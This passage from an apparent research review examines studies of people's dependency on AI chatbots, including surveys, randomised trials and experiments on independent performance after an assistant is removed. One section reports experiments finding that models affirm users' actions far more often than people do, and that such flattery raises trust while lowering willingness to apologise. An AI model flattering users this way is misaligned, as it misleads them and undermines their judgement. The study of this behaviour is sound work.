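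The table compares these results with the Spanish survey by Tran and colleagues. Each figure is the difference in score after adjusting for the other rows.

| Comparison | Instrumental, UK | Instrumental, Spain | Relationship, UK | Relationship, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more point of frequency | 1.36 | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Use on the move as well as in one place | 1.96 | 1.57 | 3.30 | No clear difference |
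| Phone instead of computer | No clear difference | No clear difference | 2.21 | 2.46 |
| Voice as well as text | 2.48 | No clear difference | 5.23 | No clear difference |

In the UK, the four measures together explained 19% of the variation in relationship dependency and 16% in instrumental dependency. In Spain, they explained 18.5% and 16.3%. More than four fifths of the variation therefore comes from other factors, including measurement error.

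The Spanish coefficients for frequency are not directly comparable with the British ones, because Tran and colleagues put two measures of frequency into the same calculation, which splits the effect between them. The link is clearer in the group averages. Instrumental dependency averaged 13.5 among people who used a model less than daily, 15.7 among those who used it once a day and 18.0 among those who used it several times a day.

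Phone users probably had higher relationship scores than computer users in both countries. Tran and colleagues' regression shows phone users scoring higher, but their table of averages shows the opposite, with 14.8 for computer users and 12.1 for phone users. The table is probably wrong, because the average for the whole sample was about 13.0, which fits the numbers of phone and computer users only if the two averages are reversed.

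The two surveys really disagree about voice. Only 50 people in the Spanish sample spoke to their model, so the survey could have missed a small effect. But the margin of error around the Spanish estimate for relationship dependency runs from about −1.0 to 2.7 points, well below the UK estimate of 5.23. Before adjustment, Spanish voice users scored 2.8 points higher than people who only typed. Much of that gap disappeared once Tran and colleagues adjusted for how often, where and on what device people used the model.

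### Who the surveys left out

Nearly everyone in the UK sample was a frequent user, so the survey provides little evidence about how dependency changes when someone goes from monthly to daily chatbot use. Dependency might rise steadily from the first use, or only among people who already use chatbots heavily.

The narrow range also makes frequency look less important than it may be in the whole population. If the slope of 1.36 held among all adults and their frequency ratings were twice as spread out, one standard deviation of use would correspond to 3.8 points of instrumental dependency instead of 1.9.

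The Spanish survey has a different problem, because Tran and colleagues selected participants partly by how dependent they felt. They included only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on it, which excluded about 15% of respondents.

This rule can hide a real link. Suppose a group has 50 frequent users and 50 infrequent users, and half of each feel dependent, so use and dependency are unrelated. If we remove the 25 people who neither use a model often nor feel dependent, all the remaining infrequent users feel dependent, compared with half of the frequent users, and frequent use seems to protect against dependency. The real survey removed a smaller share of people, but the bias is in the same direction, so the link among Spanish users in general is probably stronger than the one in the table.

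Both surveys also relied on people to rate how often they used a model. Someone who worries about needing a chatbot may call her use "very frequent" when a colleague with the same number of visits would not. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants' own accounts of being dependent did not closely match time-based measures. A better survey would take the number and length of visits from the chatbot's records.

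### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems because the researchers assign participants to conditions at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, in which researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Their average age was about 40, and nearly half already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week.

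The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of topic. People typed, spoke to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, or spoke to a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Some could talk about anything, some received a new personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest received a new impersonal topic each day, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

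The trial's main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependency. Emotional dependency, scored from 1 to 5, covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. This is closer to relationship dependency than to instrumental dependency, so the trial can't show whether people became less able to write a letter or choose a tenant by themselves.

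After adjusting for how long people talked, Fang and colleagues found that emotional dependency was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. Problematic use and loneliness were also slightly lower with both voices. These results are surprising, since people might be expected to bond more with a chatbot that sounds human. But the people who typed told the chatbot more about themselves and had more emotional conversations, possibly because typing is more private, particularly with other people nearby.

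The advantages of voice faded among people who talked for longer. Problematic use rose more steeply with longer use for the neutral voice than for text, and time spent with other people fell more steeply.

People with personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but 0.06 points less emotionally dependent than people who could talk about anything. Among people with impersonal topics, longer use was associated with a larger rise in emotional dependency. Fang and colleagues suggest that heavy users in this group may come to need the chatbot for advice and decisions, which would look more like instrumental dependency, but they did not test this.

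People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial (a coefficient of 0.10). They also showed more problematic use, were lonelier and had less contact with other people. In its review of earlier trials, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) points out that such effects are small, even though a sample of 981 makes them statistically significant.

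### What the trial can and can't show

Although the trial was randomised, its result about time is correlational, because Fang and colleagues did not assign how long each person used the chatbot. They set a minimum of five minutes and let people decide whether to continue. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. A person who had grown attached to the chatbot, or who was lonely that month, would have had a reason to keep talking.

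Fang and colleagues accounted for people's earlier emotional dependency, which helps compare people who started from a similar level. However, they first measured dependency after a week of daily conversations. If some people became attached to the chatbot in the first few days, the researchers counted that attachment as part of the starting level.

Adjusting for time can also distort the results for voice and topic, even though the researchers assigned both at random. The type of chatbot affected how long people talked, with daily averages of 4.35 minutes for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice. Comparing people who talked to different types of chatbot for the same number of minutes therefore means comparing different kinds of people.

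To see how this can go wrong, suppose that voice has no effect on dependency but adds two minutes to everyone's daily use, and that keen users are more dependent whichever version they have.

| | Minutes with text | Minutes with voice | Dependency with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Less keen users | 4 | 6 | 1 |

If a researcher compares people who talked for six minutes, the text users will be keener than the voice users. Voice will therefore seem to lower dependency by a full point, even though it has no effect.

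The adjustment has a second problem. If voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking longer, holding time constant removes the effect the researcher is looking for.

The distortion can be estimated roughly if the coefficient of 0.10 is the difference per extra minute. The 1.81 extra minutes that people spent with the engaging voice would then correspond to about 0.18 points of emotional dependency, enough to move the difference from −0.11 to +0.07. Without the adjustment, the engaging voice would therefore show slightly more dependency than text. The result for personal topics would strengthen from −0.06 to about −0.15, because people with personal topics talked for less time than people who could choose. These rough figures are a good reason not to conclude that voice protects people from dependency.

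The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare one kind of chatbot with another but can't show whether talking to a chatbot every day makes people more dependent than carrying on as before. On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with others, but Fang and colleagues accept that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

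### Trials with a comparison group

Two smaller trials did include such a comparison. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes one that Chandra and colleagues ran in summer 2024. For five weeks, 89 people talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about subjects like stress and personal struggles, while another 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependency.

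A year later, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the 149 participants again and found no significant differences between the groups in dependency, problematic use or loneliness. This is some evidence that a few weeks of emotional conversations don't lead to dependency in most people. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the margin of error on a difference is nearly 0.4 standard deviations either way, so the study could easily have missed a small lasting effect. The 35 people who did not take part again were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed, so the follow-up may have lost the people most at risk.

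Guingrich and Graziano looked at whether people keep using a chatbot once nobody is paying them to. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Fourteen of the Replika users (22%) had gone back to it, compared with 40 of the word-game players (62%). Six people were still using Replika, and 26 were still playing the games.

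Three weeks of daily use evidently does not make the average person dependent on a companion chatbot. The comparison with games shows less about dependency itself, because many people do a crossword every morning and would hardly mind missing it. It also doesn't show what happened to the six people who stayed with Replika. If a small minority of users become dependent, a trial with 65 people per group will include only a few of them, and the group's average will barely change.

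All three trials assigned small amounts of conversation to people who had not sought it out. Someone who downloads a companion app because she is lonely and talks to it for three hours a night might react differently. To test the effect of heavy use directly, researchers would have to assign different amounts of time, say ten minutes or an hour a day, and measure dependency before people began. Assigning three hours a night would be hard to justify, but researchers could pay randomly chosen heavy users to cut down for a few months.

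### Which comes first

There are three main explanations for why frequent users are more dependent. Use may cause dependency, for example if Dana gets less practice at deciding alone and loses confidence. Dependency may cause use, for example if she feels uneasy about a decision and opens the chatbot for reassurance. A third factor, such as an anxious temperament or a job full of small decisions, may cause both. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same person.

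Researchers can try to separate the first two explanations by measuring both use and dependency at two times and estimating a pair of equations, known as a cross-lagged model:

dependency₂ = a × dependency₁ + b × use₁ + error

use₂ = c × use₁ + d × dependency₁ + error

If b is above zero, heavy users became more dependent than lighter users who started at the same level of dependency. If d is above zero, dependent people went on to use the chatbot more than less dependent people who started at the same level of use. A lasting trait could still raise both numbers, so the model works best when researchers also measure the traits they suspect of doing this.

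Huang and colleagues used a model of this kind in the 2024 panel study of Chinese adolescents, but with anxiety and depression in place of use, so their results don't show whether use leads to dependency. However, as *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* notes, distress led to more dependency mainly among students who turned to AI for escape or company. Students who use a chatbot equally often could therefore face different risks, depending on why they use it.

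The one-year follow-up by Suh and colleagues had similar results in adults. How often people used AI before the 2024 trial correlated at only 0.22 with problematic use about 14 months later, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Frequency of use at the follow-up correlated at 0.44, but because both were measured at the same time, problematic use could equally be what leads people to use AI more often.

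Motives predicted problematic use better. People who wanted AI for escape, company, entertainment or practical help at the end of the 2024 trial all had higher problematic use a year later. How often they used AI by then accounted for 18% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, while using it to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60%. People who had mainly wanted practical help tended to have higher problematic use only if they also used AI in these emotional ways.

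There are reasons to discount this result somewhat. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the measures overlap. The problematic use scale includes turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which is hard to tell apart from using it "to manage my feelings". The researchers had also dropped the scale's items about distress without access and failed attempts to cut down, which come closest to dependency and loss of control. Finally, only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint for problematic use, so the study mainly compares people with little or no problem.

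A larger study, of workers, tested what dependency predicts rather than whether frequent use leads to it. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* (Wen, Lei and Liu, 2025) surveyed 1,108 employees in China three times over a year. Workers who were more dependent on AI at the start were less engaged in their work a year later (standardised coefficient −0.36), after adjusting for their earlier engagement and how much they used AI. Lower confidence in their ability to do their jobs, measured at six months, accounted for about 40% of this link.

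Because the result is adjusted for the amount of use, it suggests that dependency is more than heavy use. If two employees both use AI for an hour a day, the one who feels anxious without it is likely to be the less engaged of the two a year later.

However, Wen and colleagues measured dependency only at the start, so they can't show what caused it. They also measured confidence only once. A worker who already doubted his abilities in June might have relied on AI because of those doubts and still had them in December. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* acknowledges the same weakness in its own design. Measuring one thing in March and another in September doesn't show which changed first.

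### Traits that could explain both

If a trait causes both heavy use and dependency, dependent people should differ from others in ways unrelated to chatbots. One possible trait is adult attachment style, or how a person tends to behave in close relationships. People high in attachment anxiety worry about being abandoned, and people high in attachment avoidance dislike relying on others or letting them get close.

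Zapf, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Attached to the Algorithm*, gave the LLM-D12 and an attachment questionnaire to 515 university staff and students who had used an LLM. Instrumental dependency was highest among people high in avoidance, perhaps because people who dislike asking a colleague for help find it easier to ask a chatbot. Relationship dependency was lowest among securely attached people and highest among those who were both anxious and avoidant. The survey took place only once, but attachment style usually forms long before adulthood, so attachment is more likely to affect chatbot use than the reverse.

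In *Uncovering the Nexus Between Attitudes Toward LLMs and Problematic Dependency on Them*, Rahman, Ali and Yankouskaya (2026) applied latent profile analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar patterns of scores, to the 526 people from the UK survey. They found two groups. "Dependence-oriented" users were keener on LLMs, had higher relationship dependency and found the models more helpful in their personal lives. "Independence-oriented" users treated them as practical tools. The groups were bound to differ in dependency because the researchers used dependency scores to form them. A more informative difference is that the dependence-oriented group also had more depression and anxiety, although the survey can't show whether these came before the dependency.

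Results for other traits are less consistent. Older people had more problematic use in Suh and colleagues' follow-up and more emotional dependency in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but Zapf and colleagues found higher relationship dependency among younger adults. When Suh and colleagues tested nine characteristics together, including loneliness, impulsivity and mental health, only age clearly predicted problematic use. With 114 people, they could have missed small effects, and they consider the result inconclusive.

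The evidence that traits explain dependency is thus not strong enough to rule out an effect of use itself, and use may matter most for people who are already vulnerable. A student who asks a chatbot to explain calculus every evening may be using it productively. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* contrasts such use with a need for reassurance, which may come from insecurity or a lack of confidence in deciding alone. If an employee opens a chatbot forty times a day because she dislikes asking her colleagues for help, limiting her to ten visits would not make it easier for her to ask them.

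## Whether usefulness and trust lead to dependency

People may come to depend on a chatbot because it helps them. Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) explain in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* how this could happen. Suppose a chatbot writes Dana a good letter in a minute. She expects the next one to be good too, so spending half an hour writing one herself feels less worthwhile. As she writes fewer letters, she has fewer chances to find out that she can write them, and she credits the chatbot when a letter turns out well. She becomes less confident about writing without it, which gives her another reason to use it.

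The explanation relies on the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a task. People build this belief largely by succeeding at difficult things themselves. If the explanation is right, dependency grows out of chatbots' usefulness, and better models could make it worse. Researchers have tested parts of the explanation, mostly with one-off surveys of students.

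### Usefulness, self-regulation and procrastination

*Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI* (Liu and Liu, 2026) surveyed 1,869 students at three institutions in Changde, China. The students rated six statements about AI's usefulness, such as that it saves them time when they search for information, and completed Goh's 11-item Generative AI Dependency Scale. They also answered questions about procrastination and about metacognitive self-regulation, which is how much students plan, check and adjust their own studying.

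Students who found AI more useful were more dependent on it, with a standardised coefficient of 0.303 after adjusting for sex, age and year of study. This means that a student one standard deviation above average on perceived usefulness would be expected to score about 0.3 standard deviations above average on dependency. The link is modest, and usefulness, sex, age and year of study together explained 10.5% of the variation in dependency.

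Liu and Liu then used a mediation analysis, which divides a link between two things into a direct part and parts that run through other variables. The size of each indirect part is the product of the coefficients along its path. For example, usefulness had a coefficient of 0.254 with procrastination, which had a coefficient of 0.224 with dependency, so the part that runs through procrastination is:

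0.254 × 0.224 ≈ 0.057

The table shows all the parts. The paper gives the indirect parts only in unstandardised form, as points of dependency per point of usefulness on 1-to-5 scales.

| Path from usefulness to dependency | Standardised | Unstandardised | Share of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through lower self-regulation | 0.040 | 0.035 | 13% |
| Through more procrastination | 0.057 | 0.050 | 19% |
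| Through lower self-regulation, then more procrastination | 0.013 | 0.011 | 4% |
| Direct | 0.194 | 0.171 | 64% |
| **Total** | **0.303** | **0.267** | **100%** |

Students who found AI useful also managed their studying less and put off more work, which fits the proposed chain. A general tendency to agree with statements can't fully explain this pattern, because students who reported more self-regulation would then have reported more dependency too, but they reported less.

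But a mediation analysis can't show which variable came first. The researcher chooses the order of the variables, and the calculation doesn't test it. The same analysis can be run in reverse, from dependency to perceived usefulness, using the correlations in the paper. Self-regulation and procrastination then account for about 36% of the link between the two, the same share as before, and both versions reproduce the correlations equally well.

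A different order is also plausible. A student who leaves every essay until the last night may find a chatbot more useful than other students do. Liu and Liu cite earlier research in which students who had trouble planning and controlling their behaviour were more likely to find AI useful for academic work. They warn that their own results do not show which came first or whether one caused the other.

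### Whether confidence falls

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 576 students to test the last step of the chain, falling confidence. They measured perceived AI efficacy, which is close to perceived usefulness but also covers trust in the quality of the answers. They also measured erosion of self-efficacy, meaning how much students felt that using AI had made them less able to work alone.

The paper labels its main coefficients as standardised, but they appear to be unstandardised. It gives 0.612 for the link between perceived efficacy and erosion, for example, and the published correlation (0.472) and standard deviations (0.617 and 0.8) give exactly that figure as the unstandardised slope:

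0.472 × 0.8 / 0.617 ≈ 0.612

After conversion, the coefficient between perceived efficacy and erosion is 0.47, and the coefficient between erosion and dependency is 0.51. Their product, 0.24, is the indirect link between perceived efficacy and dependency, and makes up about 43% of the total link of 0.56. The direct link is larger, at 0.32, although the paper describes the indirect one as more pronounced.

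Even 43% may be too high, because the measures of erosion and dependency overlap. One erosion statement concerns a decline in the ability to think and solve problems independently, and one dependency statement reads "People around me have commented that I can't work/think without AI". A student who agrees with one will probably agree with the other, whatever caused the problem.

Impatience may also explain part of the link between perceived efficacy and dependency. Students who preferred quick rewards tended to rate AI as more effective and to depend on it more. Adjusting for this preference using the published correlations reduces the link from 0.56 to about 0.42.

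Another result does not fit the chain well. Zhu and colleagues asked students how confident they were that they could complete tasks independently in the area where they used AI most. More confident students were slightly more dependent on AI (a correlation of 0.235), and the link between perceived efficacy and dependency was stronger among them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that capable students know where AI adds value and build it into their work.

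Alqahtani (2026), in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, similarly found that among 227 students in Riyadh, those with higher dependency scores were more confident of succeeding in their studies. The standardised coefficient was 0.25 after adjusting for daily AI use and other characteristics. Alqahtani cites two earlier Chinese studies with conflicting results. Confident students were less dependent in one, which covered 1,142 undergraduates, and more dependent in the other.

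One reason for the conflict may be that questions about academic confidence seldom specify whether the student has AI to help. A student who always writes essays with a chatbot can honestly say that she expects to do well. Alqahtani also describes an experiment in which students who wrote with an AI tutor became more confident than those with ordinary support. This result would count against the chain only if the students were equally confident about writing alone.

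The LLM-D12 includes a statement about confidence without the model, but it counts low confidence as part of dependency, so researchers can't use that statement to test whether low confidence causes dependency. They would need to measure confidence in unaided work separately, several times, starting before people use a chatbot much. A study of 428 students that Alqahtani cites measured its variables at different times. Students with less academic confidence were more dependent later, partly because they were under more stress and found AI more useful. This supports a different order from the one Zhu and colleagues propose.

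### When a dependency scale contains usefulness

The link between usefulness and dependency is much stronger in the study by Zhu and colleagues than in Changde, with correlations of 0.555 and 0.314. The wording of the scales may explain some of the difference. Consider two statements that Zhu and colleagues gave to the same students:

- **Perceived efficacy:** "Overall, I find AI tools very useful in my work/study"
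- **Dependency:** AI has become "an indispensable part of my knowledge system"

Students who consider AI indispensable will almost always consider it useful too, so usefulness and dependency scores would correlate even if usefulness never made anyone dependent.

The AIDep-22 has an even clearer example, a statement about delegating almost all academic tasks to AI "because it performs them faster and better than I do". Someone who has a low opinion of AI's essays but panics at the thought of writing one alone would have to disagree with it, and so would get a lower dependency score.

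If overlapping statements inflate the link, it should be weaker for statements that don't mention AI's value. The dependency scale used by Zhu and colleagues has two parts. One covers building AI into one's thinking and habits, and includes the "indispensable" statement. The other covers losing autonomy. Judging by the paper's test statistics, perceived efficacy correlates at about 0.63 with the first part but only about 0.40 with the second. A correlation of 0.40 is still substantial, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the whole link. The scale used in Changde also includes statements, such as those about irritation when AI is unavailable, that someone could agree with without having a high opinion of AI.

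Finding AI helpful isn't always linked to dependency, either. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, measured 400 students' confidence in using AI, partly by asking whether they found it helpful for learning. More confident students tended to be less dependent, with a correlation of −0.49. However, the confidence scale also covers comfort with AI, technical skill and how vivid the interaction seems, so the lower dependency may be linked to one of these rather than to finding AI helpful.

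### Trust, acceptance and enjoyment of thinking

Trust might matter more than usefulness, since Dana has little reason to let a chatbot make a decision she expects it to get wrong. In the UK survey used to develop the LLM-D12, Yankouskaya and colleagues asked people how much they trusted their main model on eight points, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy. They also measured acceptance of AI in general, fear of it, and need for cognition (enjoyment of mental effort).

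The paper prints a "β" for each of these, a symbol that often means a standardised coefficient. But the largest, 0.57 for acceptance and relationship dependency, would by itself account for about a third of the variation if it were standardised, and the whole model explained only 20%. The coefficients are therefore almost certainly unstandardised, which makes them hard to compare, because trust runs from 0 to 80 and acceptance from 0 to 20. Multiplying a coefficient by the predictor's standard deviation and dividing by that of the dependency score puts them on the same footing. For trust and instrumental dependency, this gives:

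0.18 × 13.63 / 6.35 ≈ 0.39

The table shows the printed coefficients and the converted ones, which are approximate because the standard deviations of the dependency scores are estimates.

| Predictor | Instrumental, printed | Instrumental, standardised | Relationship, printed | Relationship, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in one's main model | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance of AI | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
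| Internet addiction | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Fear of AI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Need for cognition | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

After the conversion, trust is the strongest predictor of instrumental dependency, although acceptance of AI looks twice as important as trust in the printed figures. For relationship dependency, acceptance is a slightly stronger predictor than trust.

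Trust was a much weaker predictor in *To cheat or not to cheat?*, a 2026 study of undergraduates that also measured impulsivity and fear of missing out. Its standardised coefficient with AI dependence was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for impulsivity. The link with trust was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed people who had given long runs of identical answers. So some of the link between trust and dependency may come from other traits or from careless answering. Dependency could also increase trust, since a person who can't manage without a chatbot has a motive to believe it is reliable.

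Need for cognition hardly mattered in the UK survey, and neither coefficient was statistically significant. This agrees with the Turkish study of the LLM-D12, though the German one found a link between need for cognition and relationship dependency. Disliking mental effort therefore doesn't seem to be a major reason people depend on a model for decisions.

### Good answers or agreeable ones

People who call a chatbot useful may be responding to how agreeable it is. Dana can check the notice period in a letter, but when the chatbot tells her that she was right to be angry with her sister, she can't easily tell whether the answer is good or just pleasant to hear.

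In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how people respond to sycophancy, or excessive agreement or flattery. They also found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 2025 version of the paper describes two experiments, with 1,604 people, in detail.

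In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users judge who is in the wrong. The forum had decided against the person who posted. Participants then read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

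The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the flattering AI. Trust was rated from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |
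| How right their own behaviour was | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is better evidence of cause than any of the surveys. In the imagined disputes, people rated replies higher in quality when they took their side against the forum's verdict. Someone who rates AI as highly effective on a questionnaire may therefore be reporting partly that it agrees with them. They may not notice this, since participants called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

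However, the comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the other chatbot was not neutral. In the live experiment, it was instructed to treat people's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so some participants may simply have disliked being condemned. Testing a third chatbot that weighed both sides would show how much of the difference came from liking flattery and how much from disliking criticism.

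The experiments also measured intentions after a single exchange. Cheng and colleagues did not track whether people came back or felt less able to cope without the chatbot, so "promotes dependence" in the title goes further than the evidence. A 2026 survey, *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, comes closer to measuring dependency. Students who saw their AI as sycophantic were more dependent on it, and those who felt that it challenged their ideas were less dependent. However, this could also be because students who rely heavily on a chatbot give it fewer reasons to disagree.

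Flattery probably matters less for practical tasks. If a chatbot praises a broken spreadsheet formula, the user soon finds out that it doesn't work. The results are therefore more relevant to people who ask for personal advice than to those who mainly want letters drafted.

### Leaning on a better tool

A simpler explanation is that people who find AI useful score higher on dependency because sensible people rely more on a tool that works better, and are more annoyed when it breaks. On this view, the link between usefulness and dependency is not worrying. The link is stronger among confident students, which supports this explanation because they don't seem to be using AI to make up for a lack of ability.

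The results from Changde fit this reading less well, because students there who found AI useful also planned and checked their studying less. Sensibly handing over some work would not require them to plan and check less, although students who were already disorganised may have had the most to gain from AI. This reading also depends on people being able to tell when a tool is helping them, and the experiments on flattery suggest that they often can't when the question is who was right in a quarrel.

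Researchers could separate sensible reliance from dependency by making the tool worse. They might give people a good model for two months, then switch a random half to a weaker one and tell them about the switch. People who rely on the model sensibly should hand over less work, or check more of it, and feel little unease about doing so. People who keep asking the weaker model to make their decisions because they feel uncomfortable deciding alone are using it for more than its usefulness.

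## The case that habitual reliance weakens independent judgement

People can have good reasons to rely on a chatbot and still get worse at working without it. Independent judgement is the ability and willingness to reach and defend a conclusion without the chatbot, and to notice when the chatbot is wrong. Some researchers fear that people who regularly let a chatbot do their thinking lose part of this ability, and find out only when they have to work without it.

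The case relies on three mechanisms: lost practice, lower persistence and falling confidence. Suppose Dana has let a chatbot compare rental applicants for a year and now has to choose between two herself. If she has lost practice, she reads both applications carefully but misses a gap in one applicant's rental history that she would once have spotted. If she has become less persistent, she could still spot the gap but gives up after a few minutes because the work feels slow. If she has lost confidence, she judges the applicants as well as ever but doesn't trust her judgement and puts off the decision. Her manager would need to know the cause to help her, because more practice reading applications would do little if she already reads them well.

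These problems could also reinforce themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a "cognitive debt cycle" that Choudhuri and colleagues proposed after surveying 299 science and engineering students. In this cycle, students who repeatedly delegate work become less able to do it alone, so they delegate more. A survey can't show that the cycle exists. Experiments that give people a model and then take it away are a better test.

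### Taking the assistant away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In each, the researchers randomly assigned people to work with an AI assistant or alone, then removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three test problems.

In the first experiment, people worked through 12 practice problems on fractions, ranging from 5/6 − 1/3 to ((1/2 + 1/3) × 3/4) ÷ 2/5. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the result by typing "answer?". After the practice problems, the sidebar disappeared. The researchers had told participants that the assistant would be missing for some problems, but not which ones.

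Participants could skip problems, and anyone who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution. Their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, so trying one couldn't lower it. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign of low persistence.

The second experiment repeated the first with a better design. The third used reading comprehension problems. People read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether bus lanes help commuters, and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. They did five practice problems before the test. In this experiment, an answer within five seconds also counted as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

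The table shows the average share of test problems that people solved, skipped or got wrong. The share they got wrong is 100% minus the other two.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control | Wrong, AI group | Wrong, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
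| 3. Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The AI group solved fewer problems in all three experiments. It also skipped more problems, but this would explain only about half of each gap even if people would have solved every additional problem they skipped. The other half comes from people who tried and got the answer wrong, so lower persistence can't be the whole explanation.

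The evidence on persistence is also less consistent than the evidence on solving. In the second and largest experiment, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance (p = 0.24). The difference was clearer in the first experiment, which had a serious flaw, and in the third, which was the smallest.

### The flaw in the first experiment

Liu and colleagues wanted to analyse only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying the assistant's answers, even if they were bad at fractions. As a result, the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The check therefore removed the weakest people from the control group but not from the AI group.

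The size of the problem can be estimated. If the two groups were equally able at the start, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have failed the check without help. Suppose those 44 solved a fifth of the test problems. The other 141 must then have solved, on average:

(185 × 0.57 − 44 × 0.2) / 141 ≈ 0.69

The gap with the control group would shrink from 0.17 to about 0.05. If the 44 solved none of the test problems, the gap would disappear. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may have inflated the difference.

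They fixed this in the second experiment by giving everyone three easy problems before anyone had an assistant, and excluding only people who solved none of them. This removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. During practice, the control group also had a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems. It was removed before the test, so both groups saw something disappear from the screen.

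The gap in the second experiment was small, at 0.06 (Cohen's d = 0.20). Across three test problems, that is one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The gap was about the same size (0.78 versus 0.85) among people who had solved all three easy problems, so a difference in basic skill is unlikely to explain it.

Two details may still exaggerate the gap. First, the instructions encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and people may have followed that advice during the test as well. In the reading experiment, too, only the control group received advice to take their time. Second, one of the three fraction problems in the test, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the practice. Someone who had worked it out might remember the answer without being better at fractions, whereas someone who had copied it from the assistant might not remember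 it.

### People who asked for the answer

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used the assistant. The table compares their results with the control group's.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved in the test | Skipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| None | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
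| Control group | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

The losses were mostly among people who had asked for answers. They had done about as well as everyone else on the three easy problems, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the harm may come from getting direct solutions. But people chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups may not be causal.

The people who ignored the assistant show why this warning matters. Like the control group, they did every problem without AI, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with the control group's 77%. The assistant is unlikely to have improved their fractions, since they didn't use it. With only 37 people, some of the difference may be luck, but they were probably also more able or more determined to begin with. Three easy problems are too few to reveal that. Similarly, people who asked for answers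 may have been less able, or less interested in a task that paid the same however well they did.

A fairer test would randomly assign some people an assistant that gives only hints. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with high-school students in which a similar tutor partly prevented the loss.

### Learning less to begin with

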